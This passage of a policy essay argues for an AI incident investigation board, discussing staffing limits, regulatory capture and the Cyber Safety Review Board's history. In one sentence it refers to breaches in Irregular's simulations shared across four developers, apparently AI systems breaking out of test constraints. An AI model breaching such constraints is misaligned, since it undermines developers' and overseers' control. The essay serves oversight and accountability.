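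The shortage of qualified people is harder to solve. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months. If each of the 44 incidents took three researchers two months, investigating them all would take 22 people a year. Most people with the right experience work for the companies under investigation or might want to. A new board would have to choose a few incidents a year, as METR's focus on the most serious ones implies, and it would miss things. It might start with failures that several companies shared, such as the breaches in Irregular's simulations, where one inquiry could help four developers.

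Scarce expertise also makes it easier for companies to capture their overseers. Before the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because they knew the aircraft best. METR has run pilot projects with several developers, and Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that it has reason to worry about being invited back. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may have similar worries, even with no financial interest in the result.

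The United States set up an investigation board for software, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022, with members from government and industry. In April 2024 it reported on an intrusion by Chinese hackers into US officials' Microsoft email accounts. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate. None of the AI companies' own accounts comes close to such a finding about the company's leadership. Industry members evidently didn't prevent a frank report. But the board had no power to demand evidence, so it relied on companies to cooperate. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating another Chinese intrusion, into American telephone networks. An investigation board for AI would need a law that lets it demand evidence and makes it difficult for a government to dismiss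 its members in the middle of a case.
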